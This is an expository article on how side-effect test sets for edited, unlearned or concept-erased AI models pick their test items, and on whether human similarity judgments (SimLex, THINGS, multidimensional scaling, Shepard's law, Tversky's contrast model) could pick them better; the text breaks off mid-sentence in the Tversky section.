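# Using human similarity judgments to choose side-effect tests for modified AI models

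## What is a side-effect test set, and how are its members chosen today?

A side-effect test set is a collection of prompts that developers give an AI model before and after modifying it, to find unintended changes. The prompts fall outside the intended change, so a drop in performance on any of them counts as damage.

A targeted intervention changes one fact, topic, concept or behavior in a trained model and is meant to leave the rest alone. The fact, topic or concept that developers want to change is its target. A side-effect test set checks whether the intervention changed anything else. Nobody can test everything a large model knows, so the set is always a sample, and its designers must choose what to include. Many sample from the target's neighborhood, the items that count as close to the target under some measure, because they expect damage to appear there first. Some designers measure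 closeness by a shared answer or profession, others by links between web pages or by distance between a model's numerical representations, and some rely on their own sense of what belongs together. Psychologists have been measuring closeness for much longer, using people's judgments of how alike two things are and how typical a thing is of its category. Whether those judgments would lead to better test items than the current rules is an open question.

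### Four kinds of intervention

Fact editing changes one fact that a model has stored, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Researchers usually practice with false facts, such as the tower being in New York, because the model can only have got them from the edit. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME treats one layer of the model as a lookup table, in which an internal pattern for "Eiffel Tower" is the key and the tower's properties are the value. It finds a value that makes the model answer "New York", then writes the new pair into the layer's weights with the change that least disturbs the existing pairs. It uses statistics from a sample of Wikipedia text to represent those pairs, so it protects other facts in general but no specific neighbor of the edited fact.

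Unlearning aims for a model that behaves as if it had never learned certain data or a certain topic, so it would have to remove the tower's height and builder along with its location. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as an attempt to approximate the model that developers would get by retraining from scratch without the material. Retraining is too expensive to do on request, so developers adjust the existing model using two datasets: a forget set, which holds what should go, and a retain set, which holds what should stay. Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta (2026), in *Standard vs. Modular Sampling*, write the usual training objective as minimizing −L_f + λL_r, where L_f is the model's error on the forget set, L_r is its error on the retain set, and λ sets how much retention counts. Training therefore raises the error on the forget set and lowers it on the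 retain set. When developers want to remove a whole topic, the retain set is defined less precisely. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025), it only has to approximate general knowledge outside the topic.

Concept erasure applies the same idea to image generators. After a successful erasure, a prompt for the Eiffel Tower no longer produces an image of it, while prompts for lighthouses and radio masts work as before. Narrow fine-tuning is the simplest of the four: developers continue ordinary training on a small set of examples, such as sentences that place the tower in New York, with little or nothing to limit what else changes.

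### Locality, and what has to stay

An intervention has locality, which many papers call specificity, if it leaves everything outside its target unchanged. Researchers check this with must-stay items, whose answers should stay the same after the intervention. Must-change items are questions whose answers should change as a result of it. If a model is edited to say that the Eiffel Tower is in New York, a question about the Louvre's location is a must-stay item. A reworded question about the tower's location is a must-change item, and so is a question about which country the tower is in. The benchmark RippleEdits collects consequences like the change of country.

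Deciding which facts should change and which should stay takes some thought. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower out of Paris, the tower's height should stay the same, but the answer to "What is the tallest structure in Paris?" should change, even though the question never mentions the tower. If the model is instead meant to unlearn the tower, it should forget the height too. Bushipaka and colleagues give the example of Benedetto Varchi, a Renaissance historian born in Florence. A model that unlearns Varchi should lose the connection between him and Florence but keep everything else it knows about the city. If a side-effect test set includes a fact that should change or be forgotten, it penalizes a method for working correctly.

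A further complication in unlearning is that developers train on part of the retain set, to protect the neighbors, and test on the rest. *OPT-OUT* (Choi, Rim and colleagues, 2024), for instance, uses 80% of its retain questions for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing. The test questions cover knowledge much like what training protected, so a good result on them is weaker evidence about neighbors that nobody thought to protect.

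### CounterFact: neighbors that share an answer

Before 2022, researchers commonly checked a fact edit for side effects by testing the model on a single unrelated fact drawn at random from zsRE, a question-answering dataset. Plain fine-tuning looked almost harmless by this check. Meng and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, got 24.2% of the random facts right before any edit and 23.2% after fine-tuning on a single fact. They argued that the space of possible facts is so large that a random draw will seldom find the damage, so they built a dataset called CounterFact to test facts more closely related to the edited one.

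Each of the 21,919 edits in CounterFact replaces the object in a triple of subject, relation and object. For example, (Eiffel Tower, city location, Paris) might become (Eiffel Tower, city location, New York). The edit's neighbors are other subjects that have the same relation and original object in Wikidata, a public database of such triples. The tower's neighbors include the Louvre and the Champs-Élysées. Each edit comes with ten prompts about its neighbors. A neighbor passes if the edited model still gives the old answer a higher probability than the new one, so the Louvre passes when P(Paris) > P(New York). The Neighborhood Score is the share of neighbors that pass, and the Neighborhood Magnitude is the average gap between the two probabilities.

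Plain fine-tuning no longer looked harmless on these neighbors. It lowered the Neighborhood Score from 78.1 to 40.4 for GPT-2 XL and from 83.0 to 10.3 for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. With ROME, the scores fell only to 75.4 and 78.9. The sizes of the drops on zsRE and CounterFact cannot be compared, because zsRE requires the correct answer to be the model's top choice, while CounterFact's Neighborhood Score only compares two candidates. But the two tests lead to different conclusions about fine-tuning. In one of the paper's examples, two of the editing methods changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine and also made the model describe the physicist Robert Millikan as a man of medicine.

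The rule works well for detecting one kind of failure. If an edit replaces Paris with New York too broadly, the errors will appear in facts about other things in Paris. But the rule is a poor guide to closeness in general. It treats a museum and an avenue in Paris as equally close to the Eiffel Tower, and it excludes Tokyo Tower, which looks like the Eiffel Tower, because it is in Tokyo. Meng and colleagues justify the rule by saying that subjects chosen this way lie close to the target in the model's internal space, but they select the subjects using database entries, without measuring that space.

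The pass mark is also limited because it covers only two words of the model's vocabulary, as Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*. An edit that made the model place the Louvre in Rome also raised the scores of related words such as "Vatican", which a comparison of Paris with Rome would miss. They propose measuring the shift in the whole distribution over next words, as the sum over all words w of P(w) log(P(w)/P*(w)), where P and P* are the model's distributions before and after the edit.

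CounterFact's neighbors have nonetheless become standard. *Assessing Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Relation Perspective* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reused them unchanged in a benchmark for relation edits, and *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) still reports the Neighborhood Score.

### People, pages and topics

Shared answers are less useful when the target is a person, because all knowledge of that person has to be removed and there is no single fact to match. Choi and colleagues took 20 targets from the most popular pages on Wikipedia and gave each one ten neighbors. Each neighbor had to be a person whose page and the target's page linked to each other, with each name appearing at least once on the other's page. The neighbor's page also had to rank in the top ten by page views over the past three years. The 200 neighbors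 included only 144 different people, because some celebrities were chosen for several targets. This is partly because ranking by page views favors famous people, who are not necessarily close to the target.

Wikipedia Person Unlearning, the dataset that Bushipaka and colleagues extended, instead targets people with few page views, on the reasoning that realistic requests for removal come from people with a modest online presence. Its neighbors are the pages that the target's page links to, whether or not they link back. The researchers also added people of a similar profession. They first tried to collect names from Google's search suggestions, but these were often missing or inconsistent for obscure people, so they asked a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, for six names per target and picked five at random. Other researchers choose questions that match the wording of the target question, regardless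 of subject. Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, found the largest losses on questions of the same form as the target question.

When the target is a whole topic, test sets are usually chosen by domain. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) converted passages from Wikipedia articles into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning near one another, and sorted the passages into ten well-separated clusters. For each forget set of 50 passages, the near test uses other passages from the same cluster, and the distant test uses passages from the other nine. This design has two levels of distance outside the target, one more than a plain list of neighbors, but it treats all passages in the nine distant clusters as equally far away. RippleBench, another benchmark, also spaces its questions by semantic distance from the target.

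### Neighbors for image generators

*EraseBench* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for concept erasure that groups the neighbors of an erased concept by four relations. The first is visual similarity. After "cat" is erased, for example, the benchmark uses prompts for tigers, cheetahs, lynxes and panthers. The second is similar artistic style, such as Paul Cézanne for Vincent van Gogh. The third, paired names, covers things that people mention together, such as the sun and the moon. The fourth, subsets and supersets, includes guppies and koi as neighbors of the goldfish, although strictly speaking all three are members of the same category and none contains another.

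Such lists are partly made by hand. The researchers took candidates from language models, from the category tree of the image collection ImageNet and, for artists, from the WikiArt dataset. People then removed the candidates that image generators could not draw reliably. This makes the test of drawing ability fair, but it does not establish whether a lynx is closer to a cat than a panther is, and the benchmark puts both in the same group.

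Measured side effects vary a good deal with how the tested concept relates to the erased one. Amara and colleagues used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to identify what the generated pictures showed. After erasure with a method named Receler, CLIP's recognition rate fell from 85.0% to 65.4% for visually similar objects, from 92.1% to 36.7% for neighbors in the subset and superset group, from 88.5% to 57.5% for paired names, and from about 69% to 22.8% for artists. Each group has its own erased concepts, so some of the difference may come from those concepts and not from the relation. Even so, a designer who tested only visually similar objects would have thought Receler much less damaging than one who tested goldfish against koi. A locality score also means little without a measure of how well the intervention worked. Another method, UCE, barely hurt the neighbors in any group,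 but CLIP still recognized the supposedly erased object in 41.8% of its pictures, against 8.1% for Receler.

### The general exam

Many unlearning papers don't use a neighborhood and instead test the modified model on a broad benchmark, most often MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of multiple-choice questions across dozens of school and professional subjects. According to Su and colleagues, most earlier studies report aggregate scores of this kind or results from a limited set of probes, and such scores can stay high even when knowledge in the target's own domain is badly corrupted.

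Exams catch gross failure but can miss smaller, more local damage. When Choi and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to raise its error on the forget set and gave it no retain data, its MMLU score fell from 68.1 to 33.9, not far above the 25 expected from guessing. In a further experiment, they compared models that trained on general instructions alone with models that also trained on the neighboring people. The two groups forgot the target about equally well and scored similarly on general benchmarks, but the models without neighbor training did much worse on a measure that included questions about the neighbors.

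### One target, several neighborhoods

The example of Varchi shows how far the rules disagree. For each rule, the table lists whether the test would include a question about Florence, the place most obviously tied to him.

| Rule | Neighbors of Benedetto Varchi | Is Florence tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Same original answer, as in CounterFact, for the fact that he was born in Florence | Other natives of Florence, such as Dante | No, since a city has no birthplace |
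| Links from his Wikipedia page, as in the dataset that Bushipaka and colleagues extended | Florence and the other pages to which his page links | Yes |
| Links in both directions, people only, many page views, as in Choi and colleagues | Well-known people whose pages link back to his | No |
| Similar profession, as in Bushipaka and colleagues | Leonardo Bruni, Petrarch | No |
| Same form of question, as in Chang and Lee | "When was Donald Trump born?" | Only if the wording happens to match |
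| General exam | MMLU questions | Only by chance |

The people-only criterion excludes Florence, and the requirement for links in both directions would exclude it too. Bushipaka and colleagues note that Varchi's page links to Florence but Florence's page does not link back, as one would expect with a minor figure and a major city. The profession rule and the shared-answer rule also give different results, because Bruni and Petrarch were both born in Arezzo and so cannot be CounterFact neighbors for a birthplace in Florence.

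An unlearning method that damaged a model's knowledge of Florence but not of historians would fail a test built from outgoing links and pass one built from professions. A method that did the reverse would pass the first test and fail the second. Nobody appears to have run all six rules on one modified model, so the size of these disagreements is unknown, but plain fine-tuning's results on random facts and on CounterFact neighbors show that they can be large. The choice of rule also affects training. Bushipaka and colleagues found that, with two common unlearning algorithms, the model forgot its targets less thoroughly when the retain set held people of similar professions than when it held linked pages.

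### Neighbors that pass alone and fail in company

All of these rules settle which items to test. The prompt around the item turns out to matter as much. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues took CounterFact's neighbors and put the edited statement in front of each one, so that the model read something like "The Louvre is in Rome" before a question about another subject. The ranking of methods changed. On GPT-J, the Neighborhood Score of ROME fell from 79% to 33% and that of MEMIT, a successor that spreads the edit over several layers, from 82% to 40%. Fine-tuning with a cap on how far any weight may move went from 79% to 54% and came out best. (It is also bad at carrying an edit over to reworded questions, which may be part of the reason why it intrudes less.)

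Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, repeated the test on 1,683 facts and looked for the cause. After a ROME edit, GPT-J scored 79.45 on neighbors tested alone and 30.42 when the edited sentence came first. The edit caused only part of that fall, because putting the same sentence first also lowered the unedited model's score, from 82.43 to 61.99. The damage from the edit is the gap between the two models on the same prompts, which is about 3 points when the neighbor is tested alone and about 32 when the edited sentence comes first.

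The error comes from the attention heads, the components that set how much each earlier word counts when the model produces the next one. In the edited model, some heads put far too much weight on "Eiffel Tower" wherever it appears, so the model gives the new answer. When Wang and colleagues copied the original model's attention weights into ten consecutive layers of the edited model, the probability of the wrong answer fell by 54.0% on one of their two tests and by 89.6% on the other.

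Their other test covered the edited subject's remaining properties, which must stay the same but which CounterFact's rule leaves out. The score on this test fell from 79.73 to 11.94. An edited model may well answer "New York" when asked for the color of the Eiffel Tower. A list of neighboring subjects would not include that question, because it is about the edited subject itself.

Unlearning has a similar problem. *RA²* (Ling, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports "forget-adjacent utility" using ordinary MMLU questions, which, despite the name, were not selected for being near the forgotten topic. Each question is instead brought near the topic by added text, which can be a fragment of the topic inside the question, a complete question from the topic in front of it, or a short cue as a preface. The correct answer stays the same. After a method called RMU was used to make a model unlearn hazardous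 science, the model scored 56.4 on unaltered MMLU and 29.4 with a question from the forgotten topic in front. In one example, the model could name the green pigment in plants until a preface mentioned biosecurity, and then it produced gibberish. Some of the loss may again be distraction. But a model treated with the paper's own method had nearly the same MMLU score and reached 43.0 under the same condition, so at least 13 points of RMU's loss were avoidable.

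The similarity between two items and the closeness of the prompt to the target are therefore separate variables. Mentioning the Eiffel Tower in the sentence before a prompt about the Louvre doesn't make the two landmarks more alike, but the result is quite different. Even with a better way of choosing neighbors, each one would still need to be tested both alone and with the target mentioned in the prompt.

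### What a principled neighborhood would need

To defend a choice of neighbors, a designer would first have to state how they measure closeness. "Related" and "similar" are not measures, and they can select different neighbors. For example, a cup is similar to a mug but only related to coffee. EraseBench at least separates the two, with lynxes in one group and the moon in another. The Wikipedia rules mix them, since a link may connect a historian to a rival, a patron or a city.

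The measure should also be graded. Most current rules sort items into neighbors and everything else, so a developer can't see how quickly damage fades or where it stops. With graded distances, a developer could plot damage against distance, compare two methods along the whole curve, and tell whether a low score reflects a destructive method or just a harder set of neighbors.

Repeatability is a weaker requirement, but several of the current rules don't meet it. Two teams that ask a language model for historians like Varchi may get different names, and page views over the past three years depend on when someone counts them. Even a fixed rule such as CounterFact's gives different neighbors as Wikidata grows, unless the designers publish the list and everyone uses it.

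Finally, the distances need to be related to where damage occurs, or even a well-organized test will miss it. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports that retained samples closer to the forget set in the model's internal representations changed more after unlearning. But because that distance comes from the model under test, it has to be recomputed for every model and may reflect the model's own errors. Human similarity judgments would come from outside the model and could be reused across models, but they may have little to do with which facts share weights in a network.

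## How are human similarity judgments collected and turned into distances?

A test designer needs numbers for how similar a cat is to a lynx and to a lighthouse. Psychologists produce such numbers by asking many people to compare items, then looking for the set of distances that best reproduces their answers. Choices at both stages affect which items end up as neighbors.

### Ratings, arrangements and odd ones out

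The most common method is the pair rating. A participant sees two items, such as photographs of a cat and a lynx, and rates their similarity on a scale, often from 0 to 10. Because n items form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, the work grows roughly with the square of the number of items. Twelve items make 66 pairs, and *Similarity ratings for basic-level categories from the Nosofsky et al. (2018) database*, a study of rock photographs, reports that one person takes 5 to 10 minutes to rate them. A set of 120 items makes 7,140 pairs. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues, 2023) used a set of this size, for which Peterson and colleagues had collected 71,400 ratings, or ten per pair. At the pace of the rock study, those ratings would take 90 to 180 hours. The same design with 1,854 objects would take more than 20,000 hours. Long sessions also make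 the ratings less reliable, because people get tired and their standards drift.

Arranging items on a surface is faster. Participants drag pictures around a screen, putting similar ones close together, and the computer records the distance between every two pictures. In *The Pictures by Category and Similarity (PiCS) database*, each screen held 36 pictures, so a single arrangement produced 630 distances. But a screen has only two dimensions, so participants can't place four pictures equally far apart, even if they seem equally different. In *Inverse MDS*, Kriegeskorte and Mur addressed this by having each participant arrange several subsets of the items, then estimating one set of dissimilarities from all the arrangements. After the first screen, an algorithm chooses the subsets that will give the most information about the least certain distances. Participants in *The representational space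 of observed actions* had only 15 minutes for the whole task.

In the odd-one-out task, a participant sees three items and picks the one least like the other two. This avoids differences in how people use rating scales. It also gives each comparison a context. If the items are a cat, a tiger and a car, almost everyone will pick the car, but if a lynx replaces the car, participants have to consider finer differences between cats. However, the number of possible triplets grows with the cube of the number of items, so researchers who use large sets collect a small sample of triplets and use a model to predict the rest.

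With any of these methods, the answers depend on what participants take "similar" to mean. The PiCS instructions were to judge only what was visible and to ignore an object's category and function. Participants in the study of actions judged similarity of meaning. A tennis ball and a lemon might be judged similar under the PiCS instructions, but probably not if people were judging meaning.

### SimLex-999 and the wording of the question

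People easily confuse similarity with relatedness when they rate words. For years, researchers tested language models against WordSim-353, a set of word pairs with human ratings. Its instructions asked for a "similarity score" but described the top of the scale as "very closely related", and people rated coffee and cup higher than car and train. A model that correctly treated coffee and cup as different kinds of thing therefore scored lower. *SimLex-999* (Hill, Reichart and Korhonen, 2014) introduced a replacement whose raters had to distinguish similarity from relatedness.

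Of the 999 pairs, 900 came from a database of free associations, for which people wrote down the first related word that came to mind. All of these pairs were related to some degree, but only some were similar. The other 99 were unrelated. The instructions explained similarity through synonyms such as cup and mug and near-synonyms such as alligator and crocodile, and contrasted them with merely related pairs such as car and tyre. Raters also answered check questions, such as whether bread is more similar to toast or to butter. Each of the 500 raters judged 119 pairs, which took between 8 and 21 minutes, and about 50 people rated each pair.

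The average correlation between two raters was 0.67 for SimLex, compared with 0.61 for WordSim-353. To test the effect of the instructions, Hill and colleagues had 100 more people rate the WordSim pairs under the SimLex instructions. The average rating fell from 5.91 to 4.07. The new ratings correlated with the old ones at 0.73 for pairs that earlier researchers had sorted as similar, but at 0.38 for pairs that were only related. A designer who used these ratings to choose neighbors would therefore get different neighbors for the same words depending on the instructions.

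Similarity ratings alone can miss words that a side-effect test should cover. "Smart" and "dumb" scored only 0.60 out of 10 on SimLex, although people strongly associate them. A developer who changes how a model handles "smart" would still want to test "dumb". To cover both kinds of neighbor, a designer needs separate ratings of similarity and relatedness. SimLex has only 999 pairs, which is far too few to find the nearest neighbors of a chosen word.

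### The THINGS collection

The THINGS collection comes much closer to covering whole neighborhoods, at least for objects. It contains photographs of 1,854 objects with everyday names in American English. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) reports 4.70 million odd-one-out choices by 12,340 people. These choices cover less than half a percent of the 1.06 billion possible triplets of objects.

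A model called SPoSE (Sparse Positive Similarity Embedding) fills in the rest. It comes from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019). SPoSE describes each object by a list of numbers, one for each of a set of dimensions, such as being colorful or being related to animals. No number can be negative, so each one can stand for how much of a property the object has. To get the similarity S of two objects, the model multiplies their numbers dimension by dimension and adds up the results. *VICE* (2022) gives the rule that turns these similarities into choices. For objects i, j and k, the probability that a person treats i and j as the most similar pair, and so picks k as the odd one out, is

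exp(S_ij) / [exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk)].

For example, if S is 3 for cat and tiger, 1 for cat and car, and 1 for tiger and car, the model predicts that people will pick the car 79% of the time.

The fitting program learns the dimensions from people's choices. It starts with 90 dimensions of random numbers and adjusts them to make those choices as probable as possible. A penalty on the sum of all the numbers pushes most of them toward zero, so that a few properties describe each object. The program then drops any dimension on which every object scores below 0.1. Because the result depends partly on the random start, Hebart and colleagues ran the program 72 times and kept the version whose dimensions recurred most reliably in the other runs. That version had 66 dimensions, which one of the researchers examined and named. A designer can therefore see which properties make two objects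 close, which a similarity score alone would not show.

The model also gives a similarity for every pair of objects. Hebart and colleagues define it as the probability that people would pick the third object as the odd one out, averaged over all 1,852 possible third objects. They can restrict the third object to one category. If it is always an animal, cats and tigers no longer get a higher similarity for both being animals, and finer differences matter more.

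The model correctly predicted 64.1% of the choices that weren't used to fit it. Guessing would give 33.3%, and the best possible score is about 68%, because people often disagree about the same triplet. When the same person saw a triplet again after 16 to 20 others, they made the same choice 86% of the time, although some may have remembered their first answer. Part of the disagreement therefore reflects real differences between people, and the map describes an average that may not match any one person. The similarities don't seem to depend much on the fitting method. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) derived them from the same triplets in a different way, and they correlated strongly with separate ratings of 48 objects.

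THINGS is probably least precise for the closest neighbors, because random triplets rarely contain three similar objects. If a tenth of the objects were animals, only about one triplet in a thousand would contain three animals. When the collection grew from 1.46 million to 4.70 million choices, its predictions of similarity within categories improved on seven of eight existing sets of ratings, but the correlation rose by only 0.041 on average.

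The collection suits concept erasure, where the target may be a cat or a goldfish, but it has no named people, landmarks or facts, which are common targets of editing and unlearning. Researchers can apply the method to other subjects, but each one needs its own data. *Core dimensions of human material perception*, for example, used 600 photographs of materials and 1.8 million judgments. Whether people judge pictures or words may matter less. In *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (Simkova, Doerig and colleagues, 2026), 63 people judged 100 scenes and, separately, captions of those scenes, and the two sets of judgments shared much of their structure.

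### Multidimensional scaling

SPoSE works on triplets. For pair ratings and arrangements, the standard tool is multidimensional scaling (MDS), which turns a table of dissimilarities into a psychological space, a map in which similar items lie close together. Marjieh and colleagues, for example, had an average similarity s between 0 and 1 for each pair of 120 animal photographs, and used 1 − s as the dissimilarity. A program placed a point in a space for each photograph, then repeatedly moved the points to reduce the mismatch between their distances and the dissimilarities, until it could make no further improvement.

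The usual measure of mismatch is called stress:

stress = √[Σ(d_ij − t_ij)² / Σd_ij²],

where d_ij is the distance between items i and j on the map and t_ij is the distance that the judgments call for. In metric MDS, t_ij is proportional to the dissimilarity itself. Non-metric MDS uses only the order of the dissimilarities, so a pair that people rated as less similar should lie farther apart, but it doesn't matter by how much. This is a safer assumption for ratings, since a similarity of 8 need not mean twice as much as a similarity of 4. Marjieh and colleagues used the metric version to get a starting map and the non-metric version to refine it.

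The researcher also has to choose the number of dimensions. Three equally different items fit on a plane, as the corners of a triangle, but not on a line. Four equally different items need a third dimension. Adding dimensions allows a closer fit, but eventually the map starts to fit the noise in the ratings. Researchers therefore often plot stress against the number of dimensions and stop where the curve flattens, or where stress falls below 0.2, a conventional limit for an acceptable fit. Marjieh and colleagues stopped at four dimensions because stress had fallen below 0.2. A two-dimensional version of their map of animals had separate areas for herbivores, carnivores, birds, reptiles and amphibians, although the program had received no information about these groups.

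### Which kind of distance?

Any distance has to obey the metric axioms. It is never negative, it is zero only between an item and itself, and it is the same in both directions, so d(x, y) = d(y, x). It also obeys the triangle inequality, d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), so if a cat is close to a lynx and a lynx is close to a tiger, the cat can't be very far from the tiger. Human judgments sometimes break these rules, and a map can't represent those violations.

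Several kinds of distance satisfy the axioms. *REFRESH*, a paper on models of categorization, gives a formula that covers the main ones:

d(x, y) = (Σ w_i |x_i − y_i|^r)^(1/r),

where x_i and y_i are the positions of the two items on dimension i, and w_i is the weight of that dimension. With r = 1, the formula gives city-block distance, which adds up the differences as if one had to walk along a grid of streets. With r = 2, it gives Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight line. With equal weights of 1, two items that differ by 3 on one dimension and 4 on another are 7 apart in city-block distance and 5 apart in Euclidean distance.

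The choice between Euclidean and city-block distance can change which neighbor is closer. Suppose one candidate differs from the target by 3 on each of two dimensions, and another differs by 5 on only one. The first is closer by Euclidean distance (about 4.2 versus 5), but the second is closer by city-block distance (5 versus 6). Psychologists usually prefer city-block distance when people can attend to one dimension and ignore the other, as with the size and orientation of a line, and Euclidean distance when the dimensions blend in perception, as with the brightness and saturation of a color. It is less clear which distance suits historians or landmarks. A designer could try both and keep the one that better predicts judgments left out of the fitting.

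### Shepard's law

A similarity map helps predict side effects only if changes to one item spread to others in a way that depends on distance. Psychologists have studied a comparable spread in learners, called generalization. For example, someone who gets sick from one berry will avoid similar berries too. In 1987 the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed that generalization falls off roughly as exp(−d), where d is distance in psychological space. He found this pattern for geometric shapes, speech sounds and Morse code signals, and for colors in both people and pigeons.

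Shepard and Kannappan summarize Shepard's explanation in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*. The poisonous berry belongs to some natural kind whose other members are also poisonous, but the learner doesn't know how far that kind extends. Shepard represents the kind as a region of psychological space that contains the first berry but whose size and position are unknown. The more similar a new berry is to the first, the more likely it is to lie in the same region.

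The simplest case has one dimension, so that the region is an interval of some length s. If the interval contains the first berry and could otherwise lie anywhere, the chance that it also contains a berry at distance d is 1 − d/s when s is greater than d, and zero otherwise. An interval of length 10, for example, would include a berry at distance 3 in 70% of its possible positions. Since the learner doesn't know s, the probability of generalizing is an average over all lengths:

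g(d) = ∫ (1 − d/s) p(s) ds, taken from s = d to infinity,

where p(s) is the probability density of length s, given that the interval contains the first berry. Suppose the learner knows only that intervals have an average length of 1/μ. The assumption that adds the least further information (the maximum-entropy assumption) is that lengths follow an exponential distribution. Longer intervals are more likely to contain the first berry, which makes p(s) equal to μ²s·exp(−μs). The integral then comes to exactly exp(−μd), or exp(−d) if the average length is the unit of distance. Shepard found that other reasonable assumptions about size give nearly the same curve.

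Under this law, generalization is about 0.61 at distance 0.5, 0.37 at distance 1 and 0.14 at distance 2. It drops by 0.39 over the first half unit, slightly more than it drops over all distances beyond 1.

### A test with natural photographs

Most of the early evidence for the law came from small sets of simple stimuli. Marjieh and colleagues tested it on 120 photographs each of animals, fruits and vegetables. They used 214,200 existing similarity judgments and collected 390,819 generalization judgments from 2,406 people in the United States. For each generalization judgment, a person saw two photographs and judged how likely the second item was to have a certain enzyme if the first had it. The enzyme was fictitious so that nobody could answer from knowledge of biology. Because people might answer differently when the photographs swapped roles, the researchers combined the two directions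 into one symmetric score before making a map.

They then fitted curves that predict the scores from distance on the map. The table gives the share of variance each curve explained.

| Photographs | Similarity, exponential | Similarity, straight line | Generalization, exponential | Generalization, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Fruits | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
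| Vegetables | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The exponential fit better than the straight line in every comparison, clearly for similarity and narrowly for generalization. A quadratic curve fit almost as well as the exponential, so the results support a curve that falls steeply and then flattens, but not exp(−d) specifically. Some of the unexplained variance is noise. When the researchers split the generalization ratings for vegetables into two random halves, the halves correlated at only 0.19.

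The fitted curves, a·exp(−bd) + c, also had more adjustable parameters than Shepard's formula. For generalization, they leveled off at 0.15 for animals, 0.28 for fruits and 0.38 for vegetables instead of zero. One possible reason is that people think any two vegetables might share an enzyme, however different they look. The rate b also varied, from 1.5 for animals to 2.9 for vegetables, so a distance of 1 doesn't mean the same thing on every map.

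Marjieh and colleagues also correlated similarity scores directly with generalization scores, and found correlations of 0.71 for animals, 0.55 for fruits and 0.36 for vegetables. These correlations are more relevant to choosing test items than the curves are, because the curves use a separate map for each kind of judgment and so don't show how well similarity predicts generalization. The correlations suggest that similarity ratings predict generalization imperfectly even in people, though noise in the ratings probably lowered them somewhat.

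### A graded neighborhood

If damage spread like generalization, a test set would need more items close to the target than far from it, because expected damage would change fastest there. A designer with 100 items could divide them among distance bands in proportion to the drop in exp(−d) across each band.

| Distance from target | exp(−d) at the near edge | exp(−d) at the far edge | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
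| 0 to 0.5 | 1 | 0.61 | 39 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 24 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 23 |
| More than 2 | 0.14 | Approaches 0 | 14 |

Marjieh and colleagues note that very similar pairs are much rarer than dissimilar ones, so a random sample would contain few of them. This is partly why one random fact per edit was such a weak test of fine-tuning. Distant items are still useful because, if damage levels off above zero as the enzyme judgments did, only distant items can show where it levels off.

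Shepard's law describes how a learner should generalize, but a network's side effects may follow a different curve. The learner tries to infer which other things share a property, while the damage from an edit depends on which facts share weights. Developers would have to measure damage at many distances to find out whether it falls off the same way.

Even in people, the law applies only to learning from a single positive example. *Is Generalization General?* (Lee, Wills and Schlegelmilch, 2026) explains that learners who also see a contrasting example behave differently. If one shade of gray leads to an outcome and a darker shade doesn't, some people respond less as new shades get further from the first one, in a bell-shaped curve. Others learn the rule "lighter means yes" and respond most strongly to the lightest shade, which they never saw in training. Unlearning with a retain set also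 uses contrasting examples, so even a network that generalized exactly as people do might not show damage that falls off exponentially with distance from the target, and its largest errors might not be on the items closest to the target.

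## What do feature-based models capture that distances miss?

A map of psychological space gives any two items one distance, which is the same in both directions and doesn't depend on which other items people have in mind. Human judgments are less regular. In *Features of Similarity*, Tversky (1977) argued that people compare many things by matching their features, and that the resulting judgments break the rules every distance must obey. If he is right, a side-effect test that takes its neighbors from a map will leave out some items that people find similar to the target and include some that they don't. Later experiments have supported parts of his case and found other parts much weaker than they first seemed.

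### The contrast model

Tversky describes each item by a set of features. A feature can be a part, such as a beak, a property, such as size, or something more abstract, such as complexity. The similarity of item a to item b depends on the features they share and the features that only one of them has:

s(a, b) = θf(A∩B) − αf(A−B) − βf(B−A).

Here s(a, b) is the similarity of a to b, and A and B are the sets of features of a and b. A∩B contains the features they share, A−B contains those that a has and b lacks, and B−A contains those that b has and a lacks. The function f measures how salient a group of features is, so a striking or familiar feature counts for more than an obscure one. The weights θ, α and β, which are zero or positive, set how much each group matters and can change with the task.

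Tversky derived this formula by proving that if people's ranking of pairs by similarity meets five conditions, some choice of f and the weights will reproduce that ranking. One condition is that similarity must rise when two items gain a shared feature or lose a distinctive one. Another, called independence, is that the joint effect of any two of the three groups of features on the ranking can't depend on the third.

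Suppose people list four features for a penguin and six for a robin, and three of these appear on both lists. If all features are equally salient, f simply counts them. With θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the two directions give different answers:

s(penguin, robin) = 3 − (0.8 × 1) − (0.2 × 3) = 1.6

s(robin, penguin) = 3 − (0.8 × 3) − (0.2 × 1) = 0.4

The difference arises because α is larger than β. Tversky assumes that people judging how similar a penguin is to a robin focus on the penguin, the subject of the comparison, so its distinctive features reduce similarity more than the robin's do. The robin has more distinctive features, so similarity is lower when the robin is the subject. The model therefore predicts that a less prominent item will seem more similar to a prominent one than the other way around. When people judge how similar the two birds are to each other, neither is the subject,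 so α and β should be equal. With both at 0.5, the similarity is 1.0 in either direction.

Tversky also gives a ratio version, which keeps similarity between 0 and 1:

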